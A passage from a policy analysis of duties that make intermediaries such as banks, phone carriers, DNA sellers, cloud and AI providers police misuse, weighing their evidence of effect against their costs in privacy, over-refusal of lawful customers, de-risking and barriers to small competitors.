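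| Printer and software makers, for banknotes | Fairly few | Yes | Unclear | Some, from seized forgeries |
| 3D printer makers, for guns | No | Poorly | No | Little |
| Developers of open-weight models | Few at the frontier | Only as a general ability, before release | No | Little |
| DNA synthesis companies | No, though large ones dominate | The sequence, but not the purpose | Some, including other sellers and laboratory machines | Little, apart from test orders |
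| Cloud providers, for the largest training runs | Yes | The scale, but not the purpose | Yes, except for developers with their own chips | Untested |
| Sellers of access to AI models | Few at the frontier | Sometimes | No, because of open-weight models | Little |
| The chain behind AI-made sexual images | Few large payment companies, but many hosts | Easily by a nudify service, less easily by others | No | Some, from victims |

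None of the cases clearly meets all four conditions, and strength in one does little to make up for weakness in another. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrongdoers, but 80% of those it catches find another supplier. The duty then stops only 18% of wrongdoers. Catching 99% would raise this to about 20%, while halving the share who find another supplier would raise it to 54%.

This arithmetic is a reason to extend a duty to careless suppliers before demanding better checks from careful ones. A rule that binds every DNA seller would probably do more good than a slightly better screening program. This approach is less promising for AI models, because rules for sellers cannot affect the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

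### Which duties have evidence of less harm

The precursor studies come closest to showing that controls on suppliers reduced harm, because they measured hospital admissions and drug use. The best results, though, came from closing companies that were supplying drug makers, which goes further than asking honest companies to check their customers. The campaign against counterfeit software put sellers out of business, but McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether people used less pirated software.

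The evidence for the other duties is weaker. Nobody knows how much banks' reports reduce money laundering, call signing reduces fraud, or banknote detection reduces counterfeiting. For DNA and AI companies, there are tests of the safeguards or counts of what they catch, but no measure of the harm they prevent. After payment companies pressured Civitai, users moved many of the banned models elsewhere. The evidence that FOSTA harmed sex workers is better than the evidence that it reduced misuse. The duties on cloud providers and 3D printer makers are not yet in force.

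A lack of evidence does not mean that a duty has failed, especially where attacks are as rare as those with synthetic DNA. Scam calls are common enough to measure, so a lack of evidence about them is harder to justify. The study of cold medicines was possible because states introduced similar laws at different times. The telephone regulator could stagger its proposed customer checks in the same way, applying them to some groups of carriers a year before others and comparing how many scam calls each group carried. It would also need to count scam calls and losses across the whole network, because calls might fall in the first group only because scammers had moved to the second.

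## What intermediary duties cost in privacy

A company that checks its customers or watches how they use its service collects information that the state could rarely gather itself. No police force could copy the passport of everyone who opens a bank account or read every request sent to a chatbot. A government that gives these jobs to companies saves money and may avoid legal limits on its own officials, because constitutional rights mostly restrain governments. Customers can refuse only by giving up the service, and few people can realistically do without a bank account or a telephone.

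### The third-party doctrine

In January 1973 federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia served subpoenas on two banks where a suspect, Mitch Miller, had accounts. No judge had approved the subpoenas. Without telling Miller, the banks gave the agents copies of his cheques and deposit slips, which the Bank Secrecy Act had required them to keep.

Miller argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Miller* (1976), reasoning that the records belonged to the banks and that a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another", that the information will reach the government. Under this third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to a company generally loses constitutional protection for it. In *Smith v. Maryland*, Lawfare explains, the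 Court also applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a suspect dials.

Two years before Miller's case, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld banks' duty to keep these records, holding that keeping them was not a search because the government could see them only through "existing legal process". But after *Miller*, the customer had no constitutional right to challenge that process. Miller had argued that by requiring banks to keep the records and then obtaining them through legal process, the government could get around the Fourth Amendment. Justice William Brennan dissented, relying on a California ruling that a person's bank records amount to "a virtual current biography".

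The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the police had used months of a robbery suspect's phone location records. It held that obtaining at least seven days of such records is a search that requires a warrant (Dayanim, George and Walker, 2018). The Court saw "a world of difference" between Miller's bank records and an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's movements (U.S. Supreme Court, 2018). It did not overrule *Miller*, so banks' reports are still lawful. But a stored chatbot conversation can reveal much more than a deposit slip, and the user would have a good argument for similar protection.

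### Why American scanning is formally voluntary

The Fourth Amendment applies to a company's search if the state compels it, but not if the company searches for its own reasons. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the amendment applied to drug tests that federal rules required railways to carry out. It also applied to some tests that the rules authorised but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, so a search that the state compels can still be lawful.

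If Congress ordered every email provider to scan all its users' messages, defendants would argue that the provider had searched them for the government without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence. This is a major reason American law requires online services to report the child abuse images they find but not to look for them. The same argument would not help bank customers because, under *Miller*, they have no protected interest in the bank's records, even if the bank is acting for the government.

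Scanning can harm people it wrongly flags even when the provider does it voluntarily. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google had flagged photographs that a father took of his toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

### General monitoring and data retention in Europe

Under European law, an intrusion on privacy must be necessary and proportionate, even if a company chose to make it. The Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty on online services to monitor what they carry. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. Later rulings allowed blanket retention in narrower circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security, but did not allow everyone's traffic and location data to be kept to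 fight ordinary crime.

Voluntary scanning is therefore legally safer than compulsory scanning in the United States, but it needs special permission in Europe. The *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an interim law on scanning for child abuse, acknowledges that even voluntary scanning interferes with all users' privacy.

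### Suspicion reports that the customer never sees

Because banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret from their customers, a customer cannot correct a mistake in a report and may not learn why the bank closed their account. Federal law also protects the bank from lawsuits over the report.

The Supreme Court has done little to help customers with this secrecy. In *Shultz*, depositors complained that banks did not have to tell them about reports of large cash transactions, but the Court did not decide the point because none of the depositors claimed to have made such a transaction. In *Miller*, it called the banks' failure to notify the customer "a neglect without legal consequences here, however unattractive it may be". Congress responded in 1978 with a law that often gives customers notice when a federal agency requests their bank records, but the law does not cover reports of suspicious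 activity.

There are good reasons for secrecy at first. A launderer who learned of a report could move the money, destroy evidence or threaten the employee who filed it. Secrecy can also protect innocent customers, since a report records only a suspicion and publicity could ruin a business. But these reasons weaken with time, and they hardly apply to a report that has been in the database for eight years without leading to an investigation.

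One remedy is delayed notice, as in American wiretap law, which normally requires the authorities to tell the target within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones it. With millions of suspicion reports a year, notice in every case would be expensive and would show criminals which patterns banks look for. An independent inspector could instead examine samples of reports, check a customer's file on request without revealing whether it contained a report, and order mistaken reports deleted. Some critics would require a warrant before the government could see a report. That would protect customers better, but the police often have no grounds for a warrant until they have read the report.

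Europe's interim scanning law has some of these safeguards. It calls for companies to have a complaints procedure, publish their error rates and delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months, unless another law requires them to keep it. Customers of American banks have no comparable way to contest a suspicion report.

### Apple's encrypted backups

The British government can give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group challenging this power, notes that the company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one.

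Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups, so it can decrypt them when the law requires. Its optional Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the keys for most data on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backup even if a judge orders it to. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from new British users after the government reportedly demanded access. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found no deadline as of late November.

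American officials objected to the first notice. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain then narrowed its demand to British users and that Apple went back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to challenge it. In *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three of the tribunal's judges confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the notice existed, which the government had refused to do for almost two years. They have not yet decided whether it is lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027.

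The government compares the power to a house search. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home and that "the online world is no different". The comparison works for the later step, when investigators seek one suspect's data, but it is much weaker for the notice itself, which changes a product for people who are not suspected of anything.

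Liberty replies that weaker encryption would help hackers and hostile states. The Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone companies' wiretap systems make this worry more credible. Liberty cites an estimate of about 40 million British iCloud users, but the immediate loss falls on those who had chosen the stronger setting or would have. Where that setting is used, the police may lose evidence that no other company holds.

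It is also unclear how many criminals the power would catch. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew such access existed. But a careful criminal can encrypt files before uploading them, and then the police could not read them with Apple's keys.

### Scanning private messages for child abuse

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law on child sexual abuse that could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. A company cannot read such messages on its own servers, so software on the user's device would have had to check them before encryption or after decryption, a method called client-side scanning. Parliament rejected making this compulsory, and so did the national governments after years of negotiation.

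The interim law lets companies choose to scan unencrypted messages. An earlier version lapsed on 3 April 2026 after Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, as Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* (2026) reported. The replacement, adopted in July, runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

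The permanent law is still under negotiation. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages, and at least nine governments want companies to be able to search for three things:

- **Known images.** Software compares a file's digital fingerprint, or "hash", with those of images that people have already confirmed as abuse.
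- **New images.** Software has to judge a picture that is on no list.
- **Grooming.** Software looks for signs that an adult is approaching a child for sexual abuse.

Parliament's negotiators would allow only searches for known images, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Irish presidency, which negotiates for the governments, considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and going to the leaders of its political groups. The next round of talks was due on 8 December 2026.

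Child-protection bodies argue that scanning finds victims whom nobody would otherwise report. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) calls 2025 the worst year on record for the abuse material the charity found online. It says that reports fell when legal cover for scanning lapsed in 2021, depriving the police of leads, and that offenders might return to mainstream platforms if detection stopped. A fall in reports does not by itself show that more children came to harm, but some reports lead investigators to a child in danger. The case for scanning is stronger here than for fraud or copyright because the victim usually cannot complain.

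Security researchers reply that scanning on this scale would be inaccurate and easy to avoid. More than 450 signed an open letter in September 2025, according to TU Darmstadt's *Chat Control*. Muffett quotes a passage saying that accurate detection of known and new material is "simply not feasible" for hundreds of millions of users. heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that researchers welcomed the governments' decision to drop compulsory scanning on devices but warned about the risks of the voluntary version. Nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter before the December talks, according to a campaigner's account, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

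The researchers' argument is strongest against searches for new images and grooming. Matching known images needs much less judgement, and the Internet Watch Foundation considers it effective and privacy-preserving. But even a correct match can lead to a police report about someone who was sent an image without asking for it. There is also little evidence on results. EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026), a letter from civil society groups, complains that governments and the Commission reported data on the earlier law late and incompletely.

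### Identity checks and anonymous access

A duty to identify customers creates a new target for thieves, and some of the data they could steal, such as a date of birth, cannot be changed the way a password can. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had compromised an outside company handling its customer support. Discord said the breach might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

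The American telephone proposals and the DNA screening policy also call for companies to keep customers' details for a long time. This helps investigators trace old orders, but one breach can then expose people who stopped using the company years ago.

Identity checks can deter lawful use even if nobody steals the data. Someone hiding from a violent partner may want an unregistered prepaid phone, and a gay teenager in a hostile family may not want to identify themselves to a website. An employee who wants to expose wrongdoing has similar reasons to avoid a check. The loss is hard to measure because these people may just stay away.

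### What each duty requires a company to see

The duties differ greatly in how much a company must learn:

| What the company must see | Examples | What misuse of the data could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any user | Banknote detection in printers; tests of an open-weight model before release | Nothing |
| Identity | Proposed telephone customer checks; age checks that use identity documents | Who uses a service |
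| Identity and volume or pattern of use | Banks' monitoring of payments; proposed cloud checks | Habits, finances or business plans |
| Content that someone has reported | Copyright notices; requests to remove intimate images | The reported item |
| Content in general | DNA screening; AI misuse monitoring; message scanning | Research, private thoughts or relationships |

The order is approximate. Payments to a clinic or a church can reveal more about a person than an ordinary message, as Brennan recognised in his dissent. A duty near the bottom of the table can also affect fewer people than one near the top, since far more people use telephones than order DNA.

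Better design can help most with identity checks. A pornography site needs to confirm that a visitor is an adult but not who the visitor is. An organisation that has already seen the visitor's passport can issue a signed digital statement that the holder is over 18, and the site can verify the signature without receiving the visitor's name. This method is less suitable where investigators may later need to trace the customer. A third party could hold the name and release it only on a court order, but thieves would have one valuable database to attack.

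A cloud provider can learn a lot about how much a customer uses from its billing records, without opening the customer's files. Checking the content of the customer's work is harder to do privately. Encrypted DNA screening and confidential computing can keep most lawful work hidden, but someone usually has to examine what the software flags.

With client-side scanning, only matches need to leave the phone, but a group of cryptographers argued in 2021 that it still amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Users cannot easily check what is on the list of material it searches for, and a government could press for additions. The Greens' negotiator in Parliament argues that any law allowing mass surveillance would fail in court.

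Banknote detection also checks images on the user's own device, but it blocks the copy without reporting anyone. A duty to refuse can therefore intrude much less than a duty to report, if software can make the decision alone and a mistake does little harm. Refusal is less adequate for child abuse images, because blocking a picture does not help the child in it.

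## What intermediary duties cost businesses and lawful customers

A company that must prevent misuse pays for staff, software and sometimes fines. Its lawful customers face higher prices, delays and refusals. Refusals can do the most harm, because a customer who is turned away may lose far more than the profit the company gives up.

### Why a provider turns away lawful customers

Suppose a provider earns $20 from each customer, and each customer gains $500 from the service. One customer in 10,000 will misuse it and cause $1,000,000 of harm, but the provider can't tell which one. If the law fines the provider for the full harm, the expected fine is $100 per customer, which is more than the provider earns, so it refuses everyone. Serving a customer would bring the two of them $520 in total and cause $100 of expected harm, so each refusal wastes $420 on average.

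Economists usually recommend a fine equal to the harm, which works well when whoever pays the fine also receives the whole benefit of the activity. An intermediary receives only a small part of that benefit. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) made this argument about internet providers.

The same problem affects how an intermediary checks its customers. In Hamdani's main example, each photograph on a website is worth 200, one in ten infringes copyright, and the penalty for each infringement is 1,000. Two filters cost the same to run. The first catches half of the infringing photographs and deletes no lawful ones, while the second catches 60% but also deletes 10% of the lawful ones. An owner who ran the site on her own computer would choose the first filter, because she would lose the value of every deleted photograph. A hosting company paid a flat fee would choose the second,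 because it cuts the expected penalty from 50 to 40 per photograph and the host loses nothing when lawful photographs are deleted.

Universities that gave students free internet access had even less to lose from blocking too much. When the band Metallica sued Yale in 2000, the university immediately blocked the file-sharing service Napster. A survey of 50 universities found that 34% had blocked Napster. Universities began to refuse the music industry's requests once the press took an interest, so bad publicity can partly replace financial loss as a deterrent to excessive blocking.

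In principle, customers could pay providers to take the risk. The customer in the first example could offer another $80 and still be $420 better off. Hamdani gave several reasons why such bargains often fail. Customers rarely know how a provider screens them. Microsoft's Hotmail blocked some outgoing messages for months before users learned that the blocking was deliberate. A provider that promises light screening also creates evidence for anyone who later sues it, and the promise attracts wrongdoers. If their share rose to six in 10,000, the expected fine would be $600, more than the service is worth. A migrant sending $200 home can't afford an $80 surcharge.

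### De-risking by banks

Regulators call it "de-risking" when a bank drops or restricts a broad category of customers instead of assessing each one. The US Treasury published its first strategy on the problem in April 2023. *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* (2023) reports that the Treasury found profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. But profitability depends partly on the cost of anti-money-laundering checks, so this finding is consistent with Hamdani's argument.

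Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* lists the three groups that the Treasury considered worst affected by de-risking: small and medium-sized money services businesses, non-profit organisations working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American banks. When a charity that nobody suspects of a crime loses its bank account, its aid may not reach a disaster area.

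The best figures are for money-transfer firms, which carry most migrants' remittances. The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) drew on replies from 82 such firms, 25 banks and 13 governments. Almost half (46%) of the firms had been notified that a bank would close their accounts, and 28% could no longer get banking services at all. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that between 55% and 82% of responding firms in the United States, Britain and Australia had lost at least one account in the previous year.

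Firms that had lost accounts may have been keener to reply, so these percentages could overstate the problem. The World Bank also warned that too few banks replied for their answers to be statistically significant. Still, the banks and firms mentioned low profits, fear of regulators, pressure from other banks and worries about reputation as reasons for closing accounts. Neither group put actual violations of anti-money-laundering rules or sanctions among the top five reasons.

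Only two governments reported that a bank had faced a penalty over its dealings with a money-transfer firm. This may mean banks exaggerated the danger, or that they had already dropped the riskiest firms. About 85% of the governments thought banks could rely on official supervision of money-transfer firms, but only 48% of the banks agreed.

Account closures can affect whole regions. Large international banks hold accounts for banks in other countries, which need the accounts to send money abroad. The Center for Global Development reports that the large banks appeared to be withdrawing from these relationships, which had declined significantly in Africa.

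De-risking can also make laundering harder to detect. Of the money-transfer firms without banking services, 74% kept operating through other means, including personal bank accounts, other transfer firms and moving cash physically. A bank that closes an account reduces its own legal risk, but investigators may lose the record of where the money went.

### American measures against account closures

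The American measures of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern politics and religion. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to correct and prevent "politicized or unlawful debanking", according to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*. ICBA's *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities* reports that the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that backs business loans, told its lenders to stop the practice and report on their compliance.

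The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then reviewed the nine largest. In preliminary findings published in December, the OCC (2025) reported that between 2020 and 2023 the banks had restricted certain industries, for example by requiring extra approvals, often because of concern for the banks' reputations. Compliance Week's *OCC report on ‘debanking’ at nine largest US banks* (2026) says that a further report in October 2026 found that banks had denied service based on customers' social, political and religious views. Experts saw political motives behind that report and considered the risk to banks' reputations very real, according to Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026).

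Since 9 June 2026, a rule has barred the OCC and the FDIC from criticising a bank over "reputation risk". The agencies also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of a customer's beliefs or protected speech, or solely because the customer runs a lawful but politically unpopular business. The FDIC (2026) explains that supervisors could not predict how the public would react to a bank's decisions, and that the OCC's ratings of reputation risk did not help predict bank failures. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC issue reputational risk final rule* (2026).

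The new rule may help some money-transfer firms, since banks closed their accounts partly for reputational reasons. But the rule restrains regulators, so a bank may still drop customers whose fees do not cover the cost of checking them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to act against discriminatory closures by banks, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that the limits of the bureau's authority could hinder this.

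### Fixed costs and new competitors

Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, as with DNA suppliers, and can keep new ones out of a market. Suppose a compliance officer, software and an annual audit cost every provider $100,000 a year. If a new company makes an annual profit of $20 per customer before those costs, it needs 5,000 customers to break even. With 1,000 customers, it would lose $80,000 a year. An established rival with a million customers would pay 10 cents per customer.

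Large fines can fail to deter companies with few assets. A company with only $100,000 can lose no more than that, even if the fine is $1,000,000. If one customer in 10,000 is a wrongdoer, its expected loss is $10 per customer, compared with $100 for a company that can pay the full fine. It would therefore accept customers whom a richer company would refuse, and wrongdoers may gather at such companies. A regulator could require small companies to hold a licence or post a bond, but that would add another fixed cost.

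### How platforms change their prices and screening

A platform can also pass on the cost of a duty by raising its prices. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) presents a theoretical model of an online marketplace that takes a percentage of sales. Brand owners decide whether to pay to develop new products, which others may then imitate, in some cases infringing the brand owners' rights. The platform decides how thoroughly to screen out infringing imitations and what commission to charge.

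A platform with no legal duty to screen for imitations may have reason to tolerate them, because it can sometimes earn more when both the original and the imitation are on sale. A duty to screen more thoroughly protects brand owners from imitators and should encourage brand owners to develop new products. But the platform may change its commission in response.

Suppose a brand owner expects a profit of $80 and keeps $72 after a 10% commission. Better screening under the duty raises the profit to $90. If the commission rises to 15%, the brand owner keeps $76.50 and has more reason to innovate. If it rises to 25%, the brand owner keeps $67.50, less than before the duty. In the model, a duty that reduces innovation leaves society worse off overall.

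The commission doesn't always rise. Jeon and colleagues found that the presence of established brands, which have already paid for their innovations, tends to push it down. In their model, imitations do not harm buyers, who know what they are getting, so the results have little bearing on dangerous chargers or toys. The model's platform also never removes a lawful seller, whereas a real marketplace might both raise its commission and refuse unfamiliar sellers.

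### Whether large firms seek rules to burden rivals

Large companies sometimes ask for duties that would apply to themselves, as Microsoft did with customer checks. Critics reasonably suspect these companies of wanting to burden smaller rivals. Suppose a company with a million customers would have to cut its annual price by $1 to compete with a newcomer. If a rule costs the company 10 cents per customer each year but keeps the newcomer out, the company is $900,000 a year better off.

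A company that already screens its customers may support a screening rule simply to stop careless rivals from undercutting it, as in DNA synthesis. Large companies do not always welcome new duties. Banks, for example, resisted customer checks for years. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule is good. More useful tests are whether the rule imposes fixed costs that do little to prevent misuse, and whether its supporters would accept cheaper ways for small companies to comply.

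### Smaller fines and clearer standards

Lawmakers could reduce the fine to match the provider's share of the benefit. In the first example, the provider receives $20 of the $520 benefit, or about 3.8%. Setting the fine at the same share of the harm, about $38,500, would make the expected fine $3.85, so the provider would serve the customer. It would still refuse anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,900 chance of misusing the service, the point where the expected harm exceeds $520.

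A smaller fine also gives the provider less reason to pay for checks. Suppose a $50 check would catch every wrongdoer and prevent $100 of expected harm per customer. The provider would not buy it, because it would save only $3.85 in fines. Victims might also receive less compensation, and regulators would need to estimate how much customers gain from the service.

Hamdani thought reduced fines could work only where the provider loses money each time it refuses something, such as an auction site that earns a percentage of each sale. A host that charges a flat fee loses nothing by deleting one photograph, so even a small fine encourages it to delete too many photographs.

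Giving the host a share of the website's revenue may not be enough to make it use the accurate filter. Hamdani calculated that a host receiving 10% of the revenue would prefer the accurate filter if the penalty were no more than 200. But at 200, the host would do better with no filter. It would expect to break even, earning 20 per photograph and paying 20 in penalties, whereas the accurate filter would leave it with a loss of 11 because it would still pay the filter's full cost.

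A negligence standard gives providers less reason to refuse lawful customers, because they are liable only if they skip a reasonable check. If a provider would make $20 from a customer and the check costs $5, it can do the check, serve the customer and keep $15. Refusing more people would not reduce its liability. But courts must decide what is reasonable, and until they do, cautious providers may still refuse too many customers.

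A safe harbour can reduce the uncertainty by listing the required checks in advance. Laws on selling alcohol are similar. A shop must ask for identification, and can face a penalty for not asking even if the customer turns out to be an adult. But legislators may choose the wrong checks, or new technology may make the checks outdated. A provider that completes the checks also has little legal reason to do more, and the victim of a wrongdoer who passed them may get nothing from the provider.

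### Exemptions, shared tools and public money

Exempting small companies would remove the fixed cost for newcomers, but wrongdoers could move to the exempt companies. That risk may be acceptable for ordinary copyright infringement but not for DNA screening, where a wrongdoer needs only one careless seller. A sharp threshold also discourages growth. If the $100,000 cost begins at 10,000 customers, a company that reaches that number needs 5,000 more to recover its previous profit. Lawmakers could phase the duties in, or base the exemption on the product's danger instead of the seller's size.

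A free public tool for screening customers would let small companies comply without building their own. But like a shared list of abusive websites, it would spread each mistake to every company that uses it. Suppose ten companies each wrongly refuse 1% of lawful customers. If their mistakes are unrelated, hardly anyone will be refused by all ten, but if they all rely on one tool, all ten will refuse the same 1%, or 10,000 in every million. Criminals would also only need to learn how to deceive one system.

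The government could pay for the checks, as it did for some wiretap equipment. This would help small companies and make officials consider whether a duty is worth its cost. But taxpayers would bear that cost, companies would have less reason to keep it down, and the checks might stop if the money ran out. Providers would also still fear fines. In the first example, a provider with a free but useless check would still face an expected fine of $100 and refuse the customer.

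### A right to an explanation and an appeal

Hamdani suggested requiring hosts to tell customers immediately when they remove material, so that customers could supply missing information and hosts would be less eager to delete. The same idea could apply when providers refuse customers. Suppose a refused customer produces documents that reduce the estimated chance of misuse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The expected fine falls to $10, and the provider can profitably accept the customer. But if reviewing the documents costs $25 in staff time, the provider will not review them unless the law requires it.

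In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators responded to requests for guidance on how banks can communicate with customers without breaking the secrecy rules for suspicious activity reports (SARs). Their *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (FinCEN, 2026) clarified that these rules do not stop a bank from discussing suspicious activity or an account closure with its customer. The law firm Sidley points out that the statement does not require banks to explain a closure. *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (Pratt, 2026) argues that regulators should create that duty.

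Requiring banks to explain why they refuse or close accounts would help customers correct mistakes, but detailed explanations could teach launderers how to avoid detection. An independent reviewer could see the full reasons while the customer received only a summary, though this would make each refusal more expensive. An appeal would also do little for a money-transfer firm whose bank had its facts right and closed the account because the checks cost more than the bank earned in fees.
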